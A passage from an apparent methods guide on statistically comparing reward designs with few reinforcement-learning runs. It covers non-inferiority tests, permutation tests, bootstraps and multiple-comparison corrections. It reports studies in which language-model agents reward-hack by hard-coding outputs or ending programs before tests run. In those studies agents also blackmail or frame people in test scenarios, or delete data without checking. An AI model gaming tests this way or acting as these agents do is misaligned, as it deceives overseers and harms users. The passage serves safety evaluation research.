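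The formula is also useful for planning a test. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies it to a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. A developer whose old reward produces bad agents in 31% of runs could plan a test of a new reward in the same way. To be 95% confident that the new reward's rate is lower, she would need nine runs with no bad agents.

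Even a good reward can fail such a test. If a reward produces a bad run 1 time in 100, a study of 59 runs has a 45% chance of including at least one. One bad run among the 59 raises the upper bound on the rate of bad runs from 5% to about 8%. To allow for one bad run and still claim a bound of 5%, a researcher needs 93 runs.

She has to fix the number of runs in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same bound for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, and notes that the bound no longer holds if the results influence when the audit stops. It also warns that documents with a shared origin may not be independent. Training runs from a single checkpoint may not be independent either, if the claim is about other checkpoints too.

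Each run also needs enough episodes to be classified correctly. Suppose a bad agent is one that deletes files in at least 1% of episodes. By the same formula, 299 episodes give at least a 95% chance of seeing such an agent delete files. Testing 59 agents for 299 episodes each takes about 17,600 episodes, and missing 5% of bad agents raises the bound only from 5% to 5.2%.

For a claim about one finished agent, the sample size is the number of episodes, rather than runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% or more, so AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts. For a claim about the reward, 3,000 harmless episodes from one agent still count as one good run, which leaves an upper bound of 95% on the share of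 runs that produce a harmful agent.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two specific rates. Applied to training runs, the calculation shows that a small clean study is weak evidence of an improvement. Ten clean runs are only 1.7 times as likely if 5% of runs are bad as if 10% are. The ratio reaches ten to one after 43 clean runs.

A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones can reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose a red-teaming method (a deliberate attempt to provoke harm) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that one failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive test of a one-in-a-thousand behaviour. The success rate against safe models matters too, because a method that succeeds against 90% of both groups provides no information.

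### Comparing the shares of bad runs

A researcher may want to show that one reward produces bad agents more often than another. Each run is then a yes-or-no result with variance *p*(1 − *p*), which replaces σ² in the standard power formula:

*N* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Share of bad runs, one reward | Share of bad runs, other reward | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
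| 10% | 50% | 17 |
| 5% | 20% | 73 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 1% | 5% | 282 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

At $106 per run, as in the earlier budget example, telling a 1% rate of bad runs from a 5% rate would cost about $60,000. With three runs per arm, 83% of studies would have no bad runs in either arm and so could not show a difference.

*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a version of this formula that assumes the rates are not close to 0% or 100%. For small counts, researchers normally use Fisher's exact test, which needs somewhat more runs. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 50% takes about 25 runs per arm, and detecting one between 1% and 5% takes about 330 per arm.

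Classifying runs as good or bad also discards information. Comparing the agents' average cheating rates takes far fewer runs than counting how many agents exceed a threshold, unless the rates fall into two clusters.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no harm"

Suppose a new reward raises the cheating rate by 4 percentage points, and the between-run standard deviation is 3 percentage points. A study with three runs per arm will show no significant difference about three times out of four. Using fewer runs makes this result more likely, so a developer who treats it as proof of safety could make almost any reward look safe by training fewer agents.

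An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. Halsey (2025), writing for biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that the resulting p-value can count against the assumption but never in its favour. Colas and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, where a high p-value may mean that the algorithms perform equally well or that there were too few runs to detect a difference.

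Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 statements about non-significant results in paper abstracts. In 63% of them, the researchers claimed there was no effect, and in just 26% they correctly said they had found no significant difference.

A study rules out only the effects that fall outside its confidence interval. In *Why2Speak*, the 95% interval for the bonus's effect on the dependence gap runs from about −0.10 to +0.21 if both arms have the same true variance. A drop of 0.10 would be considerable damage, given that the untrained model's gap was 0.126.

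### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers face the same problem when they need to show that a cheaper or more convenient new drug isn't worse than an old one. They use a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the new drug is no worse. *Suitability Filter* (2025) applies this test to machine-learning classifiers. It assumes that performance has fallen by more than a set margin unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption.

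To test whether a reward does no harm, the researcher first chooses the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening she would still accept as "no harm". She then trains the agents and calculates the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the arms. She can claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies this rule to side effects as well as benefits in drug trials. It limits the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority to 2.5%.

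The table shows four possible results with a margin of 2 percentage points. Positive numbers mean more cheating under the new reward.

| 95% interval for the change | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to +1.5 | No significant difference | Passes |
| −3.0 to +3.0 | No significant difference | Inconclusive |
| +0.4 to +1.6 | Significantly worse | Passes |
| +2.3 to +5.1 | Significantly worse | Fails, with harm beyond the margin |

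An ordinary test can't tell the results in the first two rows apart. In the third row, the new reward increases cheating, but by less than the researcher had agreed to accept, and she should report both facts.

If the two rewards are truly equal, the number of runs comes from the same formula as before, with the margin in place of the difference to detect. *Fimasartan versus perindopril with and without diuretics*, the plan for a trial of blood-pressure drugs, uses it with a standard deviation of 13 units and a margin of 5, which gives 107 patients per group. For a between-run standard deviation of 3 points and a margin of 2, it gives

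*N* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3²/2² ≈ 36 runs per arm

The small-sample correction raises this to 37. Some researchers accept a 5% chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority instead of 2.5%, which is the same as using a 90% interval. This replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and reduces the number to about 28. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) found that a quarter of 114 trials used this weaker standard. A study that reports 28 runs per arm should therefore also report which interval it used.

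The number of runs needed depends heavily on the true difference. To have an 80% chance of passing, the study needs about 140 runs per arm if the new reward is actually 1 point worse, which is within the margin, but only 17 per arm if it is 1 point better.

With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6.8 points either side of the observed difference. Even if the two averages are identical, the study can't rule out a 6-point rise in cheating.

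A yes-or-no outcome requires a larger sample. In an example from *artbin*, a program for planning medical trials, 90% of patients survive in both groups and the margin is 5 percentage points. The trial needs 457 patients per group at the 5% standard, and more than 560 at the stricter 2.5%. A developer would need the same number of training runs with each reward to show that a new reward doesn't raise the share of bad agents from 10% to 15%.

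A poor test makes it easier to conclude that a reward does no harm. If the puzzles offer no opportunity to cheat, the detector misses most cheats, or training stops before cheating begins, the arms will look alike whatever the rewards do. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity" and describes a design that checks it with a placebo group. A developer could similarly add an arm with a reward known to encourage cheating. If agents in that arm don't cheat more than those in the others, the study can't support a claim of no harm.

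### Choosing the margin

With a between-run standard deviation of 3 points, a non-inferiority test with a margin of 8 points would need only four runs per arm. But if agents cheat on 2% of puzzles under the old reward, a new reward that raises this to 9% would be within the margin, so the developer could call it "non-inferior" even though it more than quadruples cheating.

Margins of this size are common in medicine. In the review by Totton and colleagues, the median margin for differences between two rates was 8 percentage points, and only 54% of the trials gave a reason for the margin they chose. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a systematic review, cites an earlier finding that margins often exceeded the entire benefit that treatments had shown in cardiovascular trials.

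The European Medicines Agency says the margin for a safety risk should reflect an acceptable increase in that risk, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. If a feasible trial can't rule out a relevant difference, the researchers should say so instead of picking a margin the trial can meet. The agency also says that expected advantages elsewhere don't justify a wider margin. By the same reasoning, a developer who expects a new reward to speed up training shouldn't use that to justify a wider margin for cheating. Once she has measured both effects, she can weigh them against each other.

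The people who would be harmed, or who are accountable for the harm, are better placed to set the margin for a reward than the team that designed it, because that team wants the reward to pass and knows how many runs it can do.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) preregistered a margin of 2 points of accuracy. It recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action costs much more than a human review, but notes that its comparisons could not show a margin below 2 points, so anyone who needs a smaller one would need more data.

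*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), on image generators that reward themselves, tested non-inferiority with five training seeds. Its margin was the larger of two values: half the benefit of an existing method, or twice the noise in the starting model's score. Fixing such a rule beforehand stops researchers from adjusting it to fit the results. But the noise term widens the margin when the score is noisier, and half of a large benefit may be far too much to lose.

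A margin proves little if researchers choose it after seeing the results. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) used margins to judge models of how students learn, but set them after seeing the data, and says its verdicts therefore only illustrate the method. Even a margin set in advance doesn't help if researchers ignore it. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* describes a drug trial that declared non-inferiority although its interval reached down to −1.67, beyond the margin of −1.38.

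Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, argue that reports outside drug licensing should emphasise the confidence interval over whether the treatment passed. In one HIV trial with a margin of 12 points, the interval showed that the new treatment was at most 4.7 points worse, which is more useful to know than that it passed. They also think the margin should equal the smallest difference that matters in an ordinary trial, whereas the European Medicines Agency expects it to be smaller. In tests of a reward, halving the margin quadruples the number of training runs needed.

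Small increases in cheating can also add up. If a developer changes the reward five times and the cheating rate stays within 2 points of the previous version's each time, the final rate could still be almost 10 points higher than the first. Comparing every version with the original reward prevents this.

### When the average hides the worst cases

A non-inferiority test on averages can miss a change in the worst cases. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, studied such changes in the worst episodes by training language-model agents on ordinary requests that occasionally concealed a hazard. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete three outdated database tables. Usually nothing depends on them, but in 10% of episodes they contain data that exist nowhere else. The agent can check for such data first, which reduces its reward, or delete the tables immediately.

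In the worked example, an agent that doesn't check destroys data in 10% of episodes. Each accident reduces reward by 1.5 units, so the average loss is 0.15 per episode. Checking reduces reward by 0.30 every time, so training on the average reward favours skipping the check. If checking reduced reward by 0.15, the averages would be equal, and no number of runs would reveal a difference in average reward between an agent that always checks and one that destroys data in 10% of episodes.

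A measure of the worst cases, such as the average loss in the worst 25% of episodes (the conditional value at risk), does separate the two agents. For the agent that doesn't check, these episodes include all the accidents, so their average loss is 0.10 × 1.5 / 0.25 = 0.60. For the agent that checks, it is 0.30, or 0.15 with the check that causes a smaller loss.

Dong and colleagues compared GRPO, a common algorithm that maximises the average reward, with their own method, TAP, which gives the worst attempts much more weight. The table shows the results for one of their three models, Qwen3-8B, on two sets of tasks.

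| Agent | SafeTask: harm when a hazard was present | SafeTask: safe tasks completed | CAPE-Bench: harm when a hazard was present | CAPE-Bench: safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 91.6% | 96.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% |

On CAPE-Bench, the agent's task completion rose by 21 points during GRPO training, while its rate of harm in hazardous episodes nearly tripled. A developer who looked only at completed tasks would miss the increase in harm.

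Making the penalty eight times larger reduced GRPO's harm rate on SafeTask only to 94.3%. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, which cancels most of the increase. In a group of 32 attempts with one accident, the rescaled penalty cannot exceed about 5.6, however large the original penalty is.

The results concern harm that occurs in few episodes. Dong and colleagues trained three seeds for TAP with Qwen3-8B on SafeTask and one for every other combination, so their results can't show how often GRPO would produce an unusually harmful agent. Harm rose under GRPO and fell under TAP for all three models on both sets of tasks, so luck is unlikely to explain the direction of the effect. But the researchers kept only SafeTask tasks in which skipping the check earns more on average, so the experiment can't show how common such rewards are.

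### What it costs to measure the worst runs

The same measures can describe the worst training runs instead of the worst episodes. Colas and colleagues mention high minimum performance as a possible criterion for comparing algorithms but don't pursue it. The simplest version, the worst run in each arm, is unreliable because an arm with more runs will tend to look more dangerous. If results are normally distributed, the worst run is on average 0.85 standard deviations from the mean with three runs and 1.54 with ten.

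Percentiles and averages of the worst runs don't depend on the number of runs in this way, at least in large samples, but they are less precise than the overall average. The table gives approximate numbers for normally distributed results when the new reward shifts every run by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Variance compared with the average | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all runs | 1 | 16 |
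| Average of the worst quarter | 2.0 | 32 |
| 90th percentile of harm | 2.9 | 46 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 3.7 | 59 |
| 99th percentile of harm | 13.9 | 219 |

The extra runs are worthwhile only if the new reward may affect the worst runs more than the rest. When every run shifts by the same amount, the ordinary average detects the change with far fewer runs.

A small study may contain none of the rare runs that matter most. Three runs include at least one from the worst tenth of the distribution only 27% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to raise this to 95%. For the worst hundredth, it takes 299. With fewer runs, a researcher can still estimate the 99th percentile by assuming that the results follow a bell curve, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where she has no data. If a small fraction of runs would produce a separate cluster of bad agents, the estimate could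 be far too low.

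## Testing the difference once the runs are finished

At the end of training, the researcher often has only three to five results per arm. The usual statistical tests can give conflicting results on samples this small, and some produce false positives far more often than the stated 5%. She should therefore choose both the test and the rule for scoring a run before training starts.

### A plot and one score per run

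The analysis starts with a plot that shows every run as a separate dot or curve. Colas and colleagues consider this the most informative display when there are fewer than about ten runs. It shows clusters, single extreme runs and differences in spread, all of which affect how far the researcher can trust a statistical test.

She then reduces each run to one number. The score at the last checkpoint is the simplest choice, but it can be noisy. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compared several small agents over 50 seeds each. Over the last 20 checkpoints, the score of a typical run with the DQN algorithm had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the variant and the task, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. The DQN runs spread more widely when the researchers scored each run by its final checkpoint alone. Averaging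 the last several checkpoints removes some of this noise.

### Welch's t-test

This test compares the difference between two averages with its standard error. For the eight invented agents from the start, which cheated on 18, 26, 34 and 42% of puzzles under reward A and 8, 16, 24 and 32% under reward B, it works as follows:

1. The averages are 30 and 20, so the difference is 10 points.
2. Each arm has a variance of 106.7. The standard error of the difference is √(106.7/4 + 106.7/4) = 7.3 points.
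3. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives *t* = 1.37.
4. The threshold for *t* depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how well the data determine the standard deviations. Here there are 6, which puts the 5% threshold at 2.45.
5. Since 1.37 is below 2.45, the difference is not significant (p = 0.22). The 95% interval is 10 ± 2.45 × 7.3, or about −8 to 28 points.

The test assumes that the runs are independent and their results roughly normal. Unlike the ordinary t-test, it allows the arms to have different variances. With variances *s*₁² and *s*₂² and *N* runs per arm, the degrees of freedom are

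(*N* − 1) × (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)² / (*s*₁⁴ + *s*₂⁴)

With *N* runs per arm, Welch's t-test has 2(*N* − 1) degrees of freedom when the variances are equal. The number falls towards *N* − 1 when one arm varies much more than the other, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from that arm. *Why2Speak* has three runs per arm and standard deviations of 0.091 and 0.024, so the degrees of freedom fall from 4 to about 2.3. The 95% interval then extends 0.21 on either side of the observed difference, compared with 0.15 if equal variances are assumed.

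In a 2018 tutorial by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test gave a false positive (p = 0.031) when comparing five runs of DDPG with five more runs of the same program. To find out how often this happens, they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and counted the significant differences. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time.

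In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues repeated the check with artificial distributions and found Welch's test among the most robust. However, its false-positive rate rose to about 10% when at least one arm had a skewed distribution, and adding runs did not always lower it. A reward that occasionally produces a disastrous agent creates a skewed distribution. Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level, such as 1%, when results may be far from normal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also prefers Welch's test for small independent samples, and warns that coding agents' results may split between complete success and early failure.

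### The permutation test

If the reward makes no difference to the results, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight agents into two groups of four were equally likely. The researcher calculates the difference between the group averages for each division and counts how many differences are at least as large as the observed 10 points, in either direction. In the example, 14 are, so p = 14/70 = 0.20, close to the result of Welch's test.

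A permutation test doesn't require normally distributed results, but it assumes that without an effect, both arms would have the same distribution, including the same spread. A reward that changes only how consistent the results are across runs violates this assumption, and the test may then give a significant result even though the averages don't differ. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that permutation tests control false positives even in small samples if such symmetry assumptions hold.

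With few runs, the p-value cannot fall below a certain minimum. The strongest possible result is complete separation, where every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other. Only two ways of dividing the runs between the arms are that extreme, the observed one and its reverse, where the other arm has the higher scores.

| Runs per arm | Possible divisions | Lowest two-sided p-value | Tests that can share a 5% error rate |
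|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 6 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 23 |

With three runs per arm, no result can be significant at the 5% level, however large the difference. The last column applies when a researcher makes several comparisons and divides the 5% equally among them.

A one-sided test halves the lowest p-value that a comparison can reach. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a study of safe driving agents, compared five runs of its main method with three of each baseline. There are 56 ways to divide eight runs into groups of five and three, so the lowest one-sided p-value is 1/56, or 0.018. The study registered the direction of each effect beforehand, as a one-sided test requires. It extended only the main method from three runs to five. With three runs in each group, the lowest p-value would have been 0.05. Adding runs is harmless if the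 researchers plan it in advance, but not if the decision depends on the first result.

The 2019 guide advises against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm because they gave too many false positives in its simulations. The fault was probably in the program rather than the method. An exact test can't reach significance with three runs per arm, yet the guide's test detected an effect size of 0.5 in 12% of simulations. That would happen if the program counted only the ways of dividing the runs between the arms that gave a strictly larger difference than the observed one. If every run in one arm scored higher than every run in the other, no division would give a larger difference, so the p-value would be zero. A test that also counts the observed division and any ties doesn't produce too many false positives with few runs, though it will often miss real effects.

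### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results. The researcher draws four results at random from arm A, allowing repeats, does the same for arm B, and records the difference between the two averages. She repeats this several thousand times and takes the range spanned by the middle 95% of the recorded differences as the confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, she declares that the arms differ.

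For the eight agents, this gives an interval from −2 to 22 points, much narrower than the −8 to 28 from Welch's test. The bootstrap assumes that the observed runs represent the whole distribution, and four runs can't. Resampling *N* results understates their standard deviation by a factor of √((*N* − 1)/*N*) on top of any luck in the sample, and the method makes no allowance for the standard deviation itself being uncertain. For normal results with equal variances, the approximate consequences are:

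| Runs per arm | False-positive rate at a stated 5% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 50 | 5–6% |

In the experiment with 42 real runs, Colas and colleagues measured about 10% with five runs per group. They set the minimum for a bootstrap test at 20 runs in their 2018 tutorial and raised it to 50 in their 2019 guide.

Other guides are more favourable to bootstrap intervals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them often more robust, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends them as the default because results may not be normally distributed. But the latter also shows that they can mislead when there are few runs. In its example, about 5% of DQN runs failed badly on a simple navigation task. Ten runs will include no failure about 60% of the time, and the interval is then too narrow and too optimistic. About 20 runs were enough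 for an accurate interval.

### The multilevel model

The tests above discard the individual episodes once each run has a score. A multilevel model keeps them and describes the variation at both levels. It extends the earlier formula for the result of episode *j* in run *i*:

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + β*x*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is 0 for reward A and 1 for reward B, so β is the effect of the reward. The program estimates β, the variance of the run effects *a*ᵢ and the variance of the episode noise *e*ᵢⱼ. It calculates the standard error of β from both variances, so extra episodes can't make up for having too few runs.

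When every run has the same number of episodes, the model normally gives the same result as an equal-variance t-test on the run averages, so the t-test is enough. The model is worth using when some runs have many more episodes than others, or when the design has more levels, such as several reinforcement-learning runs from each of several pretrained models. It can also include a term for the difficulty of each task. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual version models the odds of misbehaviour instead of the rate.

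The standard version of the model assumes that the run effects are normal and equally variable in both arms, and a handful of runs is too few to confirm this. Some programs also compare β with the large-sample threshold of 1.96 standard errors. With three runs per arm the correct threshold is 2.78, and using 1.96 raises the false-positive rate to about 12%. The estimated variance between runs can also be zero by chance, in which case the model treats all episodes as independent, which is the pseudoreplication it was supposed to prevent. A researcher should check the variance estimate before reading the p-value, and compare the result with a test on the run averages.

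### Nine runs of a 70-billion-weight model

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a study of reward hacking, illustrates these choices. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its instructions described both tricks. Models that learn to cheat this way can also become misaligned in other ways, such as cooperating with harmful requests.

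To test whether earlier training could prevent this, the researchers first trained a copy of the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful and acceptable, then gave it the same reinforcement learning. The arms therefore differed in their starting model rather than their reward, but the statistical problem is the same. The researchers did four runs from the document-trained model and five from the original. For each run, they averaged ten misalignment scores, eight from simulated conversations and two from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

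The documents made the results worse. The four runs that used them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs from the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the observed division gives the largest difference between the averages, so p = 1/126 = 0.008, the lowest value the test can give. When the groups differ in size, the opposite division, with the four lowest scores in the group of four, usually gives a different gap between the averages. Here the gap was smaller, so that division didn't count towards the p-value. Some researchers instead double the one-sided p-value, which would give 0.016.

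The p-value would have been 0.008 even if the two groups had been much further apart, so it is a poor measure of the size of the effect. The ranges alone show that the averages differ by between 0.08 and 0.23.

The error bars in the study's main figure come from a bootstrap of evaluation samples pooled across runs. In an appendix, Jose and Stastny acknowledge that such bars can understate the variation between runs. They also reduce each run to one score there, plot every run as a dot, and calculate the permutation tests. The appendix's error bars come from a bootstrap across the four or five runs. The run is the right unit to resample, but with so few runs the bootstrap interval is only about 55 to 65% as wide as one based on the t-distribution, so the dots and the permutation test are better evidence.

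The blackmail scenario makes up a tenth of the total score, and the document-trained model's misalignment rate on it was already about 0.9 before reinforcement learning, compared with about 0 for the original model. This scenario alone therefore put the arms about 0.09 apart at the start. Without it, reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.134 with the documents (from 0.298 to 0.432) and by 0.033 without them (from 0.265 to 0.298). The final difference was still significant (p = 0.016), and most of it arose during reinforcement learning.

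All four runs with the documents appear to start from a single document-trained model, so they are stronger evidence about that model than about training on such documents in general. The permutation test accounts only for random variation in the reinforcement learning.

### Runs that never learned to hack

Some runs in the study never learned to cheat, and their misalignment did not rise. Jose and Stastny average these runs separately from those that cheated when they plot misalignment during training. Their main comparison is between "reward hackers" from the two starting models. They report that nearly every run from the document-trained model cheated within 10 to 15 steps, and that the original model learned to cheat more slowly and less reliably. But they don't say how many runs never cheated, and it isn't clear whether other runs replaced them.

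Separating the runs makes sense for testing whether the documents protect a model that learns to cheat. But the groups may no longer be comparable, because the starting model influences which runs end up in each. Suppose, for example, that half of all runs are susceptible and would reach a misalignment score of 0.5 if they learned to cheat, while the other half would reach 0.3. Runs that don't learn to cheat stay at 0.2. In arm A only the susceptible runs learn to cheat, and in arm B every run does.

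| Runs included | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Only runs that cheated | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| All runs | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Arm B looks safer by 0.10 among the cheaters but is worse by 0.05 over all runs. More runs would not remove this bias, because it comes from looking only at the cheaters rather than from chance.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, comparing only the runs that cheated understates the harm done by the documents if the original model's cheating runs were its most susceptible ones, and overstates it if they were the least susceptible.

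A comparison of reward designs should include every run that started, whether or not the agent learned to cheat. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. A developer can't know beforehand whether her run will produce a cheating agent, so she needs the result across all runs. A secondary analysis can cover only the cheating runs, reported with the number of runs started, cheating and excluded in each arm. Runs with unusual results should also be kept. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* mentions that animal researchers commonly exclude rats that perform very badly because they know of genes that cause this, and warns that reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify dropping runs.

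### Several rewards and many measures

A study that compares five new rewards with an old one on ten behaviours makes 50 comparisons. If none of the new rewards has any effect, tests at the 5% level will still produce 2.5 false positives on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 92%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.001. A permutation test with six runs per arm can't produce a p-value that low, so the study would need at least seven runs per arm for any result to be significant.

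Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's against even one false positive and detects more real effects. The researcher sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. For example, *Shallow Beliefs* compares the document-trained model's reward hackers with two other groups, each time with and without the blackmail scenario. The four p-values are 0.008, 0.008, 0.016 and 0.024. Bonferroni multiplies all of them by 4, which leaves only the first two below 0.05. Holm multiplies them by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and all four stay below 0.05.

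The researcher also has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained language models with random rewards, ran 290 tests. It applied Holm's correction within seven families of 10 to 150 tests and again over all 290. It points out that no such correction covers earlier choices of procedure and hypothesis. If a team tries six versions of a cheating measure and reports only one, it still has to correct for all six.

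For a broad search through many behaviours, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among reported findings. At a rate of 10%, about one reported change in ten would be false on average. That rate is acceptable for a list of behaviours to investigate with new runs, but the findings would be weak support for a decision to release a model.

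Choosing one main outcome measure before training avoids most of the problem. Combining several measures into one score, as Jose and Stastny did, also reduces the number of tests. But a fall in one kind of misbehaviour can then hide a rise in another, so the researcher should still report each measure. In their study, the document-trained reward hackers scored worse than the original model's reward hackers on all ten measures.

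### Choosing the best run or checkpoint

Picking the best checkpoint or run causes the same maximization bias as picking the best of several settings. If the scores of 20 checkpoints vary independently around the same average, the best is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above it. The DQN runs above fluctuated by 5 to 21 points, so picking the best checkpoint would add roughly 10 to 40 points. Neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar scores, so the actual bias would be smaller, but it would still favour the noisier algorithm.

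Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found this error in published comparisons of algorithms that learn 26 Atari games from two to three hours of play. A newer algorithm, CURL, had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's score came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum, while DER's was an average at the end of training. When the researchers scored DER by CURL's procedure, its results were far above those reported for CURL, so the procedure affected the scores more than the algorithm did.

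In a safety comparison, a developer might train five agents with a new reward and report only the one that cheats least. She may well release that agent, but its score is not evidence about the reward unless she also picks the least-cheating of five agents trained with the comparison reward and repeats the whole procedure several times.

### Significance tests or intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend avoiding significance tests. They argue that "significant" or "not significant" is too coarse a result, that readers mistake "not significant" for proof of no effect, and that with enough data even a trivial effect becomes significant. They prefer to report the size of the difference with a confidence interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* also leans towards intervals, while Colas and colleagues lean towards tests.

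A 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero exactly when the matching test gives a p-value below 0.05, so checking only whether the interval contains zero is still a significance test. The interval also shows the range of plausible effects. A p-value is still useful when a developer has to make a yes-or-no decision by a rule fixed in advance, or when there are so few runs that only a permutation test is trustworthy.

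The chance that a significant result is a false positive is also higher than the 5% significance level. If half of the rewards a team tries have a real effect of one standard deviation, and the team trains four runs per arm, the test has a power of 22% and about 19% of the significant results are false positives. If only one reward in ten has a real effect, the share is 67%.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a different version of the bootstrap for as few as three to ten runs, which is why the advice on it seems to conflict more sharply. Their version, the stratified bootstrap, resamples the runs separately within each game and then calculates one score for all games. Three runs on 26 games provide 78 scores (Agarwal and Castro, 2022, *RLiable*). Using 200 runs of DER, Agarwal and colleagues found that the resulting confidence intervals were too narrow with three runs but reliable from about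 ten.

This works because each of the 78 scores comes from a separately trained agent. If three language models each take 26 kinds of test, there are only three independent results, so a bootstrap has to resample whole models. Most comparisons of rewards for language models are like this, so Colas and colleagues' warnings apply to them.

### The interquartile mean and the worst runs

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising scores across many games with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A few games with very high scores can dominate an ordinary mean, and the median can stay the same even if the agent does badly on nearly half the games. In their experiments, detecting an improvement took far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

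The median can hide the result that matters most for safety. Suppose that of 20 agents trained with a new reward, 16 cheat on 2% of puzzles and 4 cheat on 90%, while all 20 agents trained with the old reward cheat on 5%. The median cheating rate is lower with the new reward, even though that reward produced the four agents that cheat most.

| Summary | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cheating rate | 5% | 19.6% |
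| Interquartile mean | 5% | 2% |
| Share of agents that cheat on more than half the puzzles | 0% | 20% |

The new reward is safer by the interquartile mean, but that measure excludes disastrous agents if they make up no more than a quarter of the total, and extra runs don't fix this.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* found rare catastrophic runs of DQN in nearly every environment it tested. In a spacecraft-landing game, some agents flew off into the distance, and in a game with a cliff, some learned to jump off it immediately. The paper argues against removing such runs. It considers the interquartile mean most useful across collections of environments, which is what that measure was originally meant for.

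*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) used it within single tasks, with 50 to 100 seeds per method. On two tasks, some runs crashed early, leaving a long tail of poor results. The study also applied the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all runs from worst to best and compares the ranks of the two arms. This test includes the crashed runs but doesn't measure how far they fell below the others. It is also unreliable when the arms have differently shaped distributions. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, comparing a skewed arm with a symmetric one produced very high false-positive rates, which grew with the number of runs.

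Two other tools from Agarwal and colleagues suit safety better. A performance profile shows the share of runs above each possible score, so a group of bad runs remains visible. The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target on average, counting any score above the target as a shortfall of zero. A safety version would set an acceptable cheating rate, say 5%, and average the excess above it. In the example, the average excess is 0 points for the old reward and 17 for the new one. This average depends on a few bad runs, so it varies a great deal between small sets of runs.

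## What to do when few runs can be afforded

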